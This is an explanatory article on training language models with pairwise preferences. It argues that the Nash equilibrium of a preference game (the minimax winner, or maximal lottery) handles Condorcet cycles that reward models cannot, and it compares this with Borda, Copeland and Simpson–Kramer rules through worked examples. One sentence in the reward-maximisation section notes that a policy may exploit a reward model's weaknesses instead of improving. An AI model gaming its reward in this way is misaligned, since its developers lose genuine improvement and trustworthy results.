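# Minimax winners: the Nash equilibrium as a way to aggregate pairwise preferences in language-model training

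## Background: learning one policy from pairwise judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its output. Usually, a judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Judges disagree, so a developer needs a rule for turning their judgements into one model. The standard method fits a numerical score to the judgements and then trains the model to score highly. A proposed alternative treats the judgements as payoffs in a two-player game and trains the model towards an equilibrium strategy of that game, called the minimax winner. The main reason to consider this alternative is that a group's judgements can form patterns that no set of scores can represent.

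### Prompts, responses and policies

A user gives a language model a text prompt, x, and the model returns a text response, y. The model produces the response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The same prompt can therefore lead to different responses on different runs. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its chosen tokens, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out. The model can be treated as a policy, π, which is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. Training changes the policy by moving probability from some responses to others.

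### Collecting comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only with the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this was correct at its last update and worth checking. The judge preferred GPT-4's response. Training uses only the prompt, the preferred response and the other response, not the judge's reasons.

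Developers ask people to compare two candidate answers because this is often much less work than writing an ideal one. Liu and colleagues make this point and add that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy. Some interfaces also let the judge say how strong the preference is. Lambert's 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which has the same title as Liu and colleagues' survey) shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. The developers who used the eight-point scale still converted each rating to a binary label before training.

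Ranking several responses at once is a faster way to collect pairwise comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the model that made the method well known among developers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36.

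Practice has changed since 2022. Language models now do much of the judging, which Lambert attributes to GPT-4-class models, the first that could compare texts with reasonable consistency. In mathematics, a program can make a pair by itself from a correct solution and an incorrect one. RLHF is also now only one part of what developers do after a model's initial training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer in the expected format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In his account, RLHF largely handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and judges would probably differ on those.

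### Why the judgements need aggregating

InstructGPT's contractors had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The researchers call this quite high, and it probably is for such a varied task. If every pair of responses split the contractors in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16.

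The preference probability P(y over y') records such a split. It is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers response y to response y' for a given prompt. A tie counts as half a preference for each response, so P(y' over y) = 1 − P(y over y').

A preference probability of 0.7 may mean that y is better and 30% of judges made a mistake, such as preferring the wrong name for a president. The disagreement is then noise, and more data will average it away. Or the 30% may want something different, such as a shorter condolence letter. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that standard training implicitly treats disagreement as noise. When judges want different things, they write, fitting a reward is no longer just estimation. It becomes a form of preference aggregation, the problem long studied in social choice theory (the mathematics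 of voting). More data then measures the disagreement more precisely but doesn't resolve it. The result also depends on who the judges are. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to "human values" at large.

### Step one: fit a reward

Standard RLHF begins by training a reward model, which gives each response a single score r(x, y). With the prompt held fixed, one can write r(y). The link between scores and judgements is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

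P(y over y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic (or sigmoid) function σ turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at t = 0, about 0.73 at t = 1 and about 0.88 at t = 2, and σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Judges should therefore split evenly between two responses with equal scores, and about 73% of them should prefer a response that scores one point higher than the other. The Elo ratings of chess players work in a similar way. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding ten to every score does not change any predicted probability.

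In practice developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust it to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. For each comparison the quantity to minimise is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

This loss is 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones until the predicted probabilities match the data as closely as the scores allow.

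### Step two: maximise it, with a penalty

The second step changes the policy so that its responses score well. Left unchecked this goes wrong. The reward model is only an estimate, and Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may come to exploit its weaknesses instead of improving. Developers therefore penalise the policy for departing from a reference policy μ, usually the model from which this stage of training starts. They choose π to maximise

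average r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and the positive number τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt,

KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ),

with the sum running over all responses y. In words: take the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become, and average it over the responses the new policy produces. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If μ splits evenly between two responses and π splits 90 to 10, it comes to about 0.37. It grows without limit as π puts weight on responses that μ almost never produces.

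This objective has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues give in their tutorial. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the score:

π(y|x) is proportional to μ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ).

Suppose again that μ splits evenly between two responses, and that one scores a point higher. The trained policy produces the higher-scoring response 73% of the time with τ = 1, and more than 99.99% of the time with τ = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns a modest lead in score into near-certainty. Halpern and colleagues note that it also magnifies any error the reward model has made in combining the judges. No model's parameters can reach the exact solution over all possible texts, so developers approximate it with reinforcement-learning algorithms, of which proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best known. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO),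 skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but its loss comes from the same Bradley–Terry formula.

### A consistent group of judges with an inconsistent majority

In this example, 100 judges rank three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, from best to worst. Of these judges, 25 rank them A, B, C; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 40 rank them C, A, B. Counting how many judges prefer each response in each pair gives the following:

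| Pair | Who prefers the first response | Share | Score gap Bradley–Terry requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | the 25 and the 40 | 65 to 35 | r(A) − r(B) = 0.619 |
| B against C | the 25 and the 35 | 60 to 40 | r(B) − r(C) = 0.405 |
| C against A | the 35 and the 40 | 75 to 25 | r(C) − r(A) = 1.099 |

A majority of judges prefers response A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Voting theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. There is no Condorcet winner here, meaning a single response that a majority prefers to each of the others, because every response loses to another. Each judge has a consistent ranking from best to worst, and the cycle appears only when one combines the rankings. Psychologists have long argued over whether individuals have circular preferences, but Munos, Valko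 and colleagues (2024) stress in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a population can have them even if no individual does.

Scores cannot reproduce this cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response wins a majority exactly when its score is higher. Since 65 judges put A over B and 60 put B over C, the scores must satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C). But 75 judges put C over A, which requires r(C) > r(A). The three score gaps in the table's last column lead from A back to A, so they should sum to zero, but they sum to 2.123.

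The argument doesn't depend on the shape of σ. Any rule that gives the majority to the higher-scoring response fails in the same way, and neither a larger reward model nor more judges would help. Zeng and colleagues start their account of rewards by assuming that preferences are transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites the restriction to transitive preferences as the reason for replacing rewards with a game.

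Training on such data produces no error, however. If the judges compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for C, −0.27 for B and −0.34 for A, which is the same ranking that the Borda count, an old voting rule, gives. From these scores the formula predicts that 48% of judges prefer A to B, 43% prefer B to C and 58% prefer C to A. Each prediction is about 17 percentage points below the true share, and the first two reverse the majority preference.

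The numbers are invented. Two of these judges picked at random agree on about 56% of the comparisons, less often than OpenAI's contractors did.

### Zero-sum games

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, compares majority cycles to rock-paper-scissors, a game for which game theory has an established solution. Two players choose at the same time, and the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one gains the other loses. We can score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. No single move is safe to repeat, because an opponent who notices that a player always chooses rock can choose paper and win every round.

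The remedy is a mixed strategy, in which the player chooses each move at random with a set probability. Some mixed strategies can still be exploited. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. If the player chooses each move with probability one third, the opponent's average gain is zero whatever they play.

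When both players use that even mixture, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. This is the game's only equilibrium. If one player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities p, q and s, an opponent earns on average p − s by choosing paper, q − p by choosing scissors and s − q by choosing rock. These amounts sum to zero, so at least one is positive, giving the opponent a profitable reply, unless all three are zero, which requires p = q = s.

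John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has an equilibrium if the players may randomize among their moves. An equilibrium strategy protects a player against the worst case, but it doesn't always win as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who always chooses rock, while paper would win every round.

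A language model can already mix responses, because its policy is a probability distribution over them. The majorities among A, B and C form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, but their margins are unequal, so there is no reason to expect the even mixture to be the safe one.

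## The preference game and why its equilibrium beats or ties every alternative

Finding the safe mixture of A, B and C requires payoffs that record the size of each majority.

### From preference probabilities to payoffs

A player who gives response y against an opponent's response y' receives the payoff

M(y, y') = 2P(y over y') − 1.

Because P(y' over y) = 1 − P(y over y'), this is the share of judges who prefer y minus the share who prefer y'. Voting theorists call this difference the majority margin. It is 1 when every judge prefers y, 0 when the judges split evenly, and −1 when every judge prefers y'. In the example, 65 of the 100 judges prefer A to B, so M(A, B) = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3.

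Swapping the two responses flips the sign, since 2(1 − P) − 1 = −(2P − 1). Mathematicians call a payoff table with this property skew-symmetric (or antisymmetric). Its diagonal must be zero, because M(y, y) = −M(y, y) has no other solution: a response ties with itself. The full table for the example, with the player's response on the left and the opponent's along the top, is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
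| **A** | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| **B** | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **C** | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |

The payoff between two policies is an average over the responses each might produce:

M(π, π') = Σ π(y|x) · π'(y'|x) · M(y, y'),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. This is the long-run average score if one repeatedly draws a response from each policy, asks a random judge to choose, and counts 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The corresponding win rate is (1 + M)/2, so a payoff of 0.2 means that π wins 60% of the comparisons. When there are many prompts, M(π, π') also averages over them, but most of the argument needs only one.

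In the preference game, two players each pick a policy. If they pick π and π', the first receives M(π, π') and the second receives −M(π, π'). M is skew-symmetric for policies, as it is for responses, so M(π', π) = −M(π, π') and every policy has payoff zero against a copy of itself. One copy may produce the better response in a single round, but each is equally likely to do so.

Papers on this game use several scales. Munos and colleagues use the preference probability P itself as the payoff, so the two players' payoffs sum to one instead of zero. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) subtracts one half from P, which makes the table skew-symmetric but gives payoffs half the size of M. A policy that wins 60% of comparisons therefore scores 0.6 on the first scale, 0.1 on the second and 0.2 on M. The choice doesn't affect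 the equilibrium, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which of two policies does better against a given opponent. It does affect reported distances from equilibrium, which are twice as large on the M scale as on Chen and colleagues' scale.

With these payoffs, the even mixture is not safe. If a player gives A, B and C a third of the time each, an opponent who always answers C has an average payoff of (0.5 − 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.1 and wins 55% of the comparisons.

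### Proof of the guarantee

A cautious player judges each policy by its worst payoff against any opponent. Suppose both players must commit to a single response. The worst payoff is −0.5 for always answering A (against C), −0.3 for always answering B (against A) and −0.2 for always answering C (against B), so the best guarantee is −0.2. But a player who sees the opponent's response before choosing can always get at least 0.2, so moving second raises the guaranteed payoff by 0.4.

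Random mixing removes this advantage completely. That is the content of von Neumann's minimax theorem, which for the preference game reads

max over π of min over π' of M(π, π') = min over π' of max over π of M(π, π').

On the left, the first player chooses a policy knowing that the opponent will see it and pick the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent chooses first and the first player replies. The left side can't exceed the right, since replying is never worse than committing first. The theorem states that the two sides are equal, and the amount they share is the value of the game. Moving second gives no advantage because an opponent who sees a mixed policy learns its probabilities but not which response it will produce next.

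Skew-symmetry fixes the value of this game at zero, whereas in most zero-sum games the value has to be computed. The opponent can copy whatever policy the first player commits to, which makes the payoff zero. So the worst payoff of any policy is at most zero, and so is the left side of the equation. On the right side, the first player can copy the opponent, so that side is at least zero. Since the two sides are equal, both must be zero.

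Now let π* be a policy that attains the maximum on the left. Its worst payoff is the value of the game, so

M(π*, π) ≥ 0 for every policy π.

When judges compare π* with any alternative, π* wins at least half of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. This guarantee makes π* a candidate target for training.

The copying argument shows that no policy can have a worst payoff above zero. We need the minimax theorem to show that some policy reaches zero. This isn't obvious, because in the cycle among A, B and C no single response does.

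The theorem also guarantees that at least one such π* exists if responses have a maximum length, because there are then finitely many responses and a player may choose any distribution over them. The proof's only assumption about preferences is that the probability of preferring y to y' and the probability of preferring y' to y sum to one. It doesn't require scores, transitivity or consistent judges.

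### One policy for both players

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, but a developer wants one model, and in the preference game both players can use the same policy, π*. If the second player uses π*, the first player's payoff from any policy π is M(π, π*) = −M(π*, π), which is at most zero. The first player already gets zero by playing π*, so it can't gain by switching, and the same holds for the second player. The pair (π*, π*) is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and π* is a minimax winner.

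Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove the same result differently in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They start with any equilibrium pair (p, q) and show that swapping the players' roles gives another equilibrium, (q, p). In a zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies from different pairs can be combined freely, so (p, p) and (q, q) are equilibria too. A developer can therefore look only for equilibria in which both players use the same strategy, and can train a single model to play both sides.

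### Solving the example

Let a, b and c be the probabilities that π* gives to A, B and C. An opponent who always gives the same response has one of these average payoffs:

- always A: 0.3b − 0.5c
- always B: 0.2c − 0.3a
- always C: 0.5a − 0.2b

At equilibrium none of the three can be positive. Multiply the first by a, the second by b and the third by c, and add them up. Every term cancels and the total is zero, as it has to be, since the sum is the payoff of π* against itself. If a, b and c are all positive, then three payoffs that are each zero or negative can only add to zero in this way if each one is zero. That requires 3b = 5c, 2c = 3a and 5a = 2b, and the only probabilities that satisfy these equations are

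A 0.2, B 0.5, C 0.3.

An equilibrium must include all three responses. If a mix leaves out A, for example, an opponent can always answer B and beat every C, so the mix can't include C either. That leaves only B, which loses to A. The equilibrium is therefore unique. Against this equilibrium, always answering A earns 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0, B earns 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0, and C earns 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.

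In any three-way cycle, the weight of each response is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets half of the probability because the margin between C and A is 0.5, the largest in the table. Though that margin doesn't involve B, C's large win over A makes C a strong reply, and B is the only response that beats C, so the mixture needs a lot of B to offset C's advantage. If a few more judges came to prefer A to B, C's weight would rise and A's would fall slightly.

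The rule reproduces other published examples. Swamy and colleagues use a cycle with margins of 0.4, 1 and 1, and give its equilibrium weights as 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of judge, each of whom cares about only one of the three pairs. The margins and weights are equal when the types are equally common, and the weights shift slightly if one type is slightly rarer.

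Now suppose the model can also produce a fourth response, D, which loses to each of A, B and C by 90 to 10. Each of them then has a payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 against D. The old mixture is still an equilibrium, since A, B and C score zero against it as before and D scores −0.8. This mixture, π*, gives no weight to D and wins 90% of comparisons against a rival that always answers D.

π* ties exactly against A, B, C or any mixture of them, and wins only to the extent that the rival produces D. A rival that gives D one time in ten loses by 0.08, a 54% win rate for π*. An equilibrium policy beats rivals that give responses judges broadly reject, but, as in rock-paper-scissors, it gains nothing from a rival's poor choice among A, B and C. A policy that always answers C would win 75% of comparisons against one that always answers A, while π* would win 50% against the same rival.

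### When a single response takes all the probability

If there is a Condorcet winner, w, the only equilibrium strategy is to always answer w, with no randomness. This is an equilibrium strategy because its payoff is never negative. An equilibrium strategy never loses overall, but a policy that sometimes gives other responses would lose to a rival that always answers w. The rival would tie whenever the policy produced w and win on average whenever it produced anything else.

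If w beats each rival, it receives all the probability, whether the majorities are 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. With only two responses, the equilibrium is therefore plain majority rule. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, plot the probability of the first response as a function of its support, and it jumps from zero to one as support passes 50%. The equilibrium mixes responses when majorities conflict, but it does not mix them merely because judges disagree, so it does not give each group of judges a proportional share of the probability.

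### Larger sets: a linear program

For more than a few responses, solving equations by hand is impractical, but the problem has a standard form that computers handle well. Choose the probabilities π(y) and a number v to

maximise v, subject to

Σ π(y) · M(y, y') ≥ v for every response y',

Σ π(y) = 1, and π(y) ≥ 0 for every response y.

The sums run over y. Each constraint on the first line covers an opponent who always gives one particular response, and v is the payoff that π guarantees against all of them. Checking these opponents is enough because the payoff against a mixed opponent is an average of payoffs against single responses, and an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. The problem contains only sums of unknowns multiplied by constants, so it is a linear program, and fast, reliable algorithms for solving linear programs have existed for decades.

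With D included and its probability written as d, the constraints for the example at v = 0 are:

- against A: 0.5c − 0.3b − 0.8d ≥ 0
- against B: 0.3a − 0.2c − 0.8d ≥ 0
- against C: 0.2b − 0.5a − 0.8d ≥ 0
- against D: 0.8(a + b + c) ≥ 0

Adding 0.2 times the constraint for A, 0.5 times the constraint for B and 0.3 times the constraint for C cancels a, b and c and leaves −0.8d ≥ 0. The probability of D must therefore be zero, which leaves the equations already solved for the other three.

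The highest attainable v is always zero, as the proof showed, so a program that returns anything else has a mistake in its payoff table or its arithmetic. *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory* (Rivest and Shen, 2010) uses a linear program of this kind to decide elections. In one example, 100 voters rank four candidates. Three of the candidates form a cycle with margins of 20, 40 and 20 votes, and every voter ranks the fourth last. The program gives the three candidates in the cycle probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and gives the fourth zero.

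For a language model, this method works only on a short list of candidate responses. A list of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs to judge. No computer could process the set of all possible responses, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens. Halpern and colleagues therefore separate the case of one prompt with a finite set of candidates, where the linear program gives the exact equilibrium, from open-ended generation, where developers can only approach the equilibrium by training.

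### How many equilibria there are

If two responses split the judges 50 to 50, they tie, so any mixture of them is an equilibrium. More generally, Brandl (2016) points out in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a mixture of two equilibria of a zero-sum game is also an equilibrium, so the game has either exactly one equilibrium or infinitely many.

The equilibrium is usually unique when margins can take any value. Brandl shows that it is unique with probability one if the payoffs come from a continuous probability distribution. It is also unique whenever an odd number of judges each give a full ranking without ties, as the economists Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton showed in a 1997 paper. The vote margin between any two responses is then odd, so it cannot be zero.

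An even number of judges allows exact ties, which can leave the game with more than one equilibrium. Rivest and Shen simulated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters, and only 77.1% had a unique equilibrium. For the rest, they propose choosing the most balanced equilibrium, the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. Two responses that tie would then each get a probability of one half.

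Chen and colleagues remark that preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria. This conflicts with Brandl's result if it is meant to apply to margins in general. It is more plausible for data with exact ties, such as data from small panels of judges, and for lists that contain the same answer twice, since the two copies can split their combined probability in any way. The number of equilibria does not affect the guarantee, because every equilibrium policy beats or ties every alternative, including the other equilibria.

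A unique equilibrium always mixes an odd number of responses. It can't mix exactly two, because each would have to score zero against the mixture, which is possible only if the two tie with each other. Shifting a little weight from one to the other would then produce another equilibrium. Brandl extends this argument to every even number, using the fact that a skew-symmetric table with an odd number of rows always has determinant zero. The example fits this pattern, since its equilibrium uses three of the four responses.

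The number of responses in the equilibrium mixture depends on how orderly the preferences are. If payoffs are random and each is as likely to be positive as negative, Brandl finds that every odd-sized set of responses is equally likely to be the set the equilibrium uses, so with 30 responses it would use 15 on average. Realistic preferences are much more orderly. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig, under several assumptions about how voters form preferences, in which the equilibrium used fewer than four alternatives on average, even when there were 30 to choose from.

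### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee applies to π*'s average win rate, but an individual user sees only one response. In the example with 100 judges, π* answers A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%. Against a rival that always answers C, it loses 75 to 25 when it answers A, wins 60 to 40 when it answers B, and ties when it answers C. Its average win rate is 0.2 × 25% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 50%. Any other policy would also give users responses that lose to a rival, because in a cycle every response has an alternative that most judges prefer.

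With many prompts, M(π, π') averages over them, so a policy can win on average while losing badly on some. If it wins 70% of comparisons on three fifths of the prompts and 30% on the rest, its overall win rate is 54%. An exact equilibrium π* doesn't have this weakness, provided that policies can be adjusted on each prompt separately. If π* lost to some response on one prompt, a rival could give that response there and copy π* on all the other prompts. The rival would win on that prompt and tie on the rest, which contradicts the guarantee that no policy beats π* overall. The argument covers every prompt with a positive probability of occurring, and Munos and colleagues assume that all prompts have one. But the condition of separate adjustment may not hold for a neural network, because all prompts share the same parameters and changing the response to one usually changes the responses to others.

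The minimax theorem requires the set of available policies to be convex: for any two policies in the set, the policy that tosses a coin and then responds as one or the other is also in the set. The set of all probability distributions over responses meets this condition. The set containing only "always A", "always B" and "always C" lacks these mixtures, which is why its best guarantee was −0.2 instead of zero. Swamy and colleagues assume both convexity and compactness, a technical condition that ensures the best policy exists.

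Using a neural network does not guarantee a convex set of policies, because averaging two networks' parameters generally does not average their response probabilities. For example, suppose a toy model with one parameter θ gives A, B and C the scores 0, θ and 2θ, and makes each response's probability proportional to e raised to its score. For every θ, the square of B's probability then equals the product of the other two. The equilibrium gives B probability 0.5 and the other two 0.2 and 0.3, and 0.5² does not equal 0.2 × 0.3, so no θ produces it. The model's safest policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.20, 0.31 and 0.49, and an opponent can beat it 52 to 48 by always answering B or always C.

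A large language model is far more flexible than this, and the shortfall for any one prompt may be negligible, but the theorem doesn't show that it is. A formal way around the problem is to let each player choose a probability distribution over whole networks, as Swamy and colleagues do in their definition of the minimax winner. The set of these distributions is convex by construction. If the original set of policies is also convex, a single policy can reproduce the mixture. If not, a developer would have to store several networks and pick one at random for each prompt, which is expensive with models of this size.

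### Where the idea came from

Germain Kreweras described the equilibrium in 1965 as a way to decide elections that have no Condorcet winner. Peter Fishburn proposed it independently in 1984, worked out its properties and named it maximal lotteries, the term voting theorists still use. A lottery is a probability distribution over candidates, and it is maximal if voters on average like it at least as much as any other.

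Unlike the modern version, Kreweras's used only the sign of each margin, as Brandl and colleagues note, so a win by 51 to 49 counted as much as a unanimous one. Under that rule A, B and C would each get one third. If payoffs count judges instead of majorities, an opponent can beat that mixture by always answering C. Fishburn allowed any payoff that depends on the margin and changes sign with it. Cubing the margins, for example, would raise B's probability from 50% to 78%. Adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but a nonlinear change can alter it. Using the plain margin is therefore a choice, and it is the one under which "beats or ties" refers to the share of individual judgements won.

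Brandl and colleagues list later rediscoveries of the idea by political scientists in 1992, economists in 1993, mathematicians in 1995 and computer scientists in 2010. The computer scientists, Rivest and Shen, wrote in an April 2010 draft that, to their surprise, their system appeared to be new. By the workshop version that September, they had found Fishburn's paper and credited both him and Kreweras. They derived the equilibrium by having two voting systems compete on the same ballots, rather than by listing properties a voting system should have. Each system scores a point for every voter who prefers its winner to the other's. A system is optimal if no other outscores it on average, which happens only if it draws the winner from an equilibrium of the margin game. They called this the GT method, for game theory.

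Machine learning researchers took up the idea through dueling bandits, a problem in which an algorithm must find good options by repeatedly picking two and learning only which one won. In 2015, Miroslav Dudík and colleagues studied a version where the best option depends on the situation, and named the equilibrium the von Neumann winner. In 2023, Yuanhao Wang, Qinghua Liu and Chi Jin extended the approach from single choices to sequences of actions by reducing learning from preferences to finding an equilibrium in a special class of multi-step games.

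Papers by Munos and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues followed at almost the same time, and both appeared at the same machine-learning conference in 2024. Munos and colleagues applied the game to text summarisation with language models and called the approach Nash learning from human feedback. Swamy and colleagues tested theirs on simulated control tasks and chose the name minimax winner because of its older roots in voting theory. The name can mislead readers who know that field, because voting theorists also use "minimax" for a different rule, which picks the single candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. In the example, that rule always picks C, which would lose 60 to 40 to a rival that always answers B.

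## How its choice differs from that of reward models and other voting rules

In the example with 100 judges, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put C first, but the minimax winner answers B half the time and C only 30% of the time. Both results come from the same judgements. They differ because a reward model measures each response against a fixed pool of other responses, while the minimax winner must be preferred at least half the time against any opponent, including one chosen to beat it.

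### What a reward model ranks by

The pool consists of the responses a developer collects for comparison, weighted by how often each appears. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against a response drawn from this pool. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem for the case where the developer knows every preference probability and the reward model can give each response any score. If a finite best fit exists, its scores rank the responses exactly by Borda score.

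The proof is short. If one raises r(y) slightly, the average loss changes in proportion to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)],

where z is a response drawn from the pool. At the best fit this is zero for every y, so the average win rate that the scores predict for y equals its true average win rate. The predicted average rises with r(y) and depends on y in no other way, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

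If A, B and C are equally common in the pool, C wins 57.5% of its comparisons with the other two, B wins 47.5% and A wins 45%. The fitted scores predict that A wins 48% of the time against B and 42% against C. Each prediction is about 17 points off, but the errors are in opposite directions, so the average is still 45%.

A different pool of responses can produce a different ranking even if the judges' preferences stay the same. Suppose four of every six responses in the pool are C, one is A and one is B. If a comparison between two copies of the same response counts as a tie, B now wins 54.2% of its comparisons, C 52.5% and A 35.8%, so the reward model ranks B first. If four of the six are B instead, A comes first. Munos and colleagues argue more generally that a reward model depends on the distribution of responses in its training data, while a preference model is essentially independent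 of that distribution because it takes both responses as input.

In game terms, a policy that maximises the fitted reward is a best response to the pool, meaning that no other policy has a higher win rate against the pool. The minimax winner is a best response to itself. If the pool contained A, B and C in the equilibrium proportions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, each would win half of its comparisons, so the fitted reward would score them equally.

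### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice for each pair and treat the minority's votes as noise. Every recorded win rate is then 0% or 100%, and with an even pool a response's average win rate depends only on how many majority contests it wins. Ranking by that number is Copeland's rule. In the example, A, B and C each win one contest and lose one, so a reward model trained on majority labels gives them equal scores, and the second step of training leaves the reference policy unchanged.

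Swamy and colleagues liken reward models in general to Copeland's rule. Their formula for the Copeland winner adds up a response's payoffs against all the alternatives. When every comparison is either unanimous or tied, as in their example, this sum is wins minus losses, which is the Copeland score. When the margins vary in size, the sum is a rescaled Borda score. Borda therefore describes reward models better when training uses each judge's own choice, and Copeland describes them better when the judges are unanimous or the developer has replaced their choices with majority labels.

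Borda can pass over a Condorcet winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by 3 to 2. But red wins seven of its ten comparisons, blue six and green two, so a reward model fitted to these judgements puts red first. Without green, which nobody prefers to red, blue would beat red 3 to 2 and the model would put blue first.

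Red is a defensible choice, because it is everyone's first or second preference and two of the five put blue last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours such compromises, and they report the classic criticism that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Rankings alone can't show which colour would please the group more, because they don't record how strongly anyone feels.

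Copeland's rule picks blue, and it always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. A reward model trained on majority labels would also favour blue, though its loss has no finite optimum here because nothing in the data beats blue. Blue's score therefore keeps rising until training stops.

Voting theorists also use the name "minimax" for the Simpson–Kramer rule, which picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. The names overlap partly because Swamy and colleagues cite Simpson and Kramer, alongside Kreweras and Fishburn, for the minimax winner, but define it as the equilibrium over mixtures.

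| Rule | What it goes by | 100 judges | Five people, three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, even pool | average win rate | C | red |
| Copeland | number of majority wins | A, B and C tie | blue |
| Simpson–Kramer | smallest worst defeat | C | blue |
| Minimax winner | equilibrium of the preference game | A 0.2, B 0.5, C 0.3 | blue |

### Equilibria that a fitted reward misses

Swamy and colleagues prove that, for some preferences and some reference policy, neither standard RLHF nor DPO produces the minimax winner. Their proof sketch uses three responses, a uniform reference policy and preferences whose only equilibrium gives the responses probabilities (x, x, 1 − 2x), with x between 1/3 and 1/2. A reward function can score one response highest, tie two for highest, or tie all three. A policy that maximises the reward would then put all its probability on one response, split it evenly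 between two, or split it evenly among all three, and none of these is the equilibrium.

That list of outcomes assumes a very weak penalty for leaving the reference policy. A stronger penalty produces uneven mixtures, but they can still differ from the equilibrium. In the cycle with margins of 0.4, 1 and 1, response 1 beats response 2 by 70 to 30, every judge prefers 2 to 3, and every judge prefers 3 to 1. The equilibrium gives responses 1 and 2 the same probability, 5/12. But their average win rates are 35% and 65%, so training on the fitted reward from a uniform reference policy makes response 2 more likely than response 1 at every strength of the penalty.

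Fitted scores fail similarly in the example with 100 judges. With a uniform reference policy, they give C, B and A probabilities of about 40%, 31% and 29% at τ = 1, and about 91%, 6% and 3% at τ = 0.1. C stays more likely than B at every τ. The reward r(y) = τ · log(π*(y)/μ(y)) would produce the equilibrium, but fitting scores to the comparisons doesn't find it, and writing it down requires knowing π*.

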